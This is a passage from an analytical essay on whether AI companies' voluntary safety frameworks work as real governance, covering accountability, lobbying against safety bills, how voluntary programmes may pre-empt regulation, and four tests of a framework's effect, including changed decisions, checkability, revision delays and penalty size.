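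One of the four is accountability, which Rost divides into three requirements: outsiders can see what a company does, a body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. He finds none of these in the voluntary commitments, but he rates the US regulator of medical devices as strong because it reviews evidence before a device goes on sale and can order a recall.

The ratings are one person's judgement, as Rost says. He treats SB 53 mainly as an incident-reporting law, but it also makes some frameworks enforceable, so some commitments deserve a higher rating for consequences than his implies. His point that companies judge whether they meet their own standards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, is harder to answer.

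Anthropic's use of its policy further supports the critics. After Coxon resigned, Anthropic responded by citing its Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence of its care, and City AM described the policy as setting out when to slow development. By then, the policy required a delay only in two unlikely situations that depend on competitors. It seems to have kept much of its value as reassurance even though it no longer contained the promise that had made it famous.

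### Lobbying against one's own principles

The Index's reviewers found that several companies came closer to opposing safety laws than to supporting them, although a company that believes in its safety rules might be expected to support laws that hold its rivals to them. They criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, reversing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and having a connection to Leading the Future, an AI industry campaign fund. They also contrasted the public warnings of Google's Demis Hassabis with a company that was "largely uncooperative on policy".

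Opposing a bill doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may want regulation and still think a particular bill is badly written. It helps to look at what the company proposes instead. The reviewers viewed Anthropic's record more favorably, but a draft federal bill it had written leaked to the press in October 2026. Safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

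Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He explained that a few congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's existing proposals as a bill. The draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, including Amodei's ideas on pacing, which were too new. Mowshowitz answers that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it. His argument is stronger, because Congress usually weakens bills as it negotiates, so a company that wants a strong law has little reason to open with a modest one. Cimino's explanation is plausible for pacing, but the advocates objected mainly to what the draft contained.

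### Whether voluntary action weakens the demand for law

Companies may not even need to lobby if their promises persuade people that a law is unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019) tested this idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* They ran experiments to measure how learning about voluntary environmental programmes affected support for government rules among voters, activists and government officials, three groups that often press for regulation.

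Fairly modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek much stricter regulation. Activists and officials reacted like voters, which is striking because they have more reason to be suspicious of industry promises. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The experiments measured what people said they wanted, not whether a legislature dropped a bill, and they didn't concern AI. If the result carries over, incomplete participation makes safety frameworks less effective at forestalling law, because anyone can point out that Mistral and DeepSeek have none. A pact signed by nearly all the well-known companies, like the White House accord, should be more effective. Getting every company to join makes voluntary rules more useful as governance, but it may also make a law seem less urgent.

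A voluntary programme can make a law less likely to pass and still leave the public better off. In another illustration with invented numbers, a law would cut some risk by 60% and has a 50% chance of passing, so the expected cut is 30%. A voluntary programme would cut the risk by 20% for certain, and the law would replace it if it passed. If the programme lowers the law's chances to 40%, the expected cut rises to 36% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 20%). If it lowers them to 20%, the expected cut falls to 28%. The public is better off with the programme as long as the law's chances stay above 25%.

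The record in AI is mixed. Business groups cited the White House commitments when they opposed SB 1047, as one would expect from the experiments. Yet three states have since passed laws based on company frameworks. Voluntary rules may weaken the case for strict laws while making mild ones easier to pass. That would fit both the experiments and California's choice of SB 53 over SB 1047.

### Four tests

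A framework can be both good publicity and good governance, so the company's motive is a poor way to tell them apart. Four questions about the framework's effects are a better test.

**Did the framework change a costly decision?** A careful decision is evidence that a safety framework governs a company only if the framework required it and the company would probably have acted differently without the framework. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand was costly, but Anthropic based it on limits on military use, not on its safety framework. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, from general release. That decision is evidence that Anthropic can show restraint, but its main safety policy can't explain it, because the company had removed cyberattacks from the policy two months earlier.

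A company's finances can show whether it could afford to follow its safety framework. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances to support a pause in training. Mowshowitz calculates that the company now has about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and had $131 billion on hand before its listing. With the $107 billion it has raised since, its cash would cover less than a third of those commitments. Anthropic could still sell existing models during a pause, so it wouldn't run out of money at once. But a company that needed to be able to pause for long would probably have committed to less.

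**Can outsiders check compliance?** That takes more than a published document. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing was complete only "after some period of broad internal use", and the institute couldn't find out what happened in that period. The general public doesn't have to do the checking, as INPO's confidential inspections show. A rule also has to be clear enough to check, as xAI's limit on lying was.

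If a company can loosen a safety rule overnight, the rule is more a forecast of the company's behaviour than a promise. A ban on revisions would be worse, because it would preserve mistakes. A possible compromise is to delay any loosening, which SB 53 does not require. Suppose the developer of Heron, an imaginary model, could tighten its rules at any time but had to wait six months before a looser rule took effect. It could still correct a bad test, but it couldn't loosen a rule to beat a competitor that was a week from launch.

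Whether a penalty deters a company from breaching its safety framework depends on how large the penalty is compared with what the company gains, and on how likely the company is to get caught. Suppose that skipping a safeguard lets a company launch early and earn an extra $100 million, and that it has a 20% chance of getting caught. A fine of $1 million would then cost it $200,000 on average, which is too little to matter. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the breach unprofitable. Lawsuits, lost customers and resignations can add to the cost, but they are much less predictable than a fine.

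The penalty also has to reach companies that promise very little, or it will reward vague rules.
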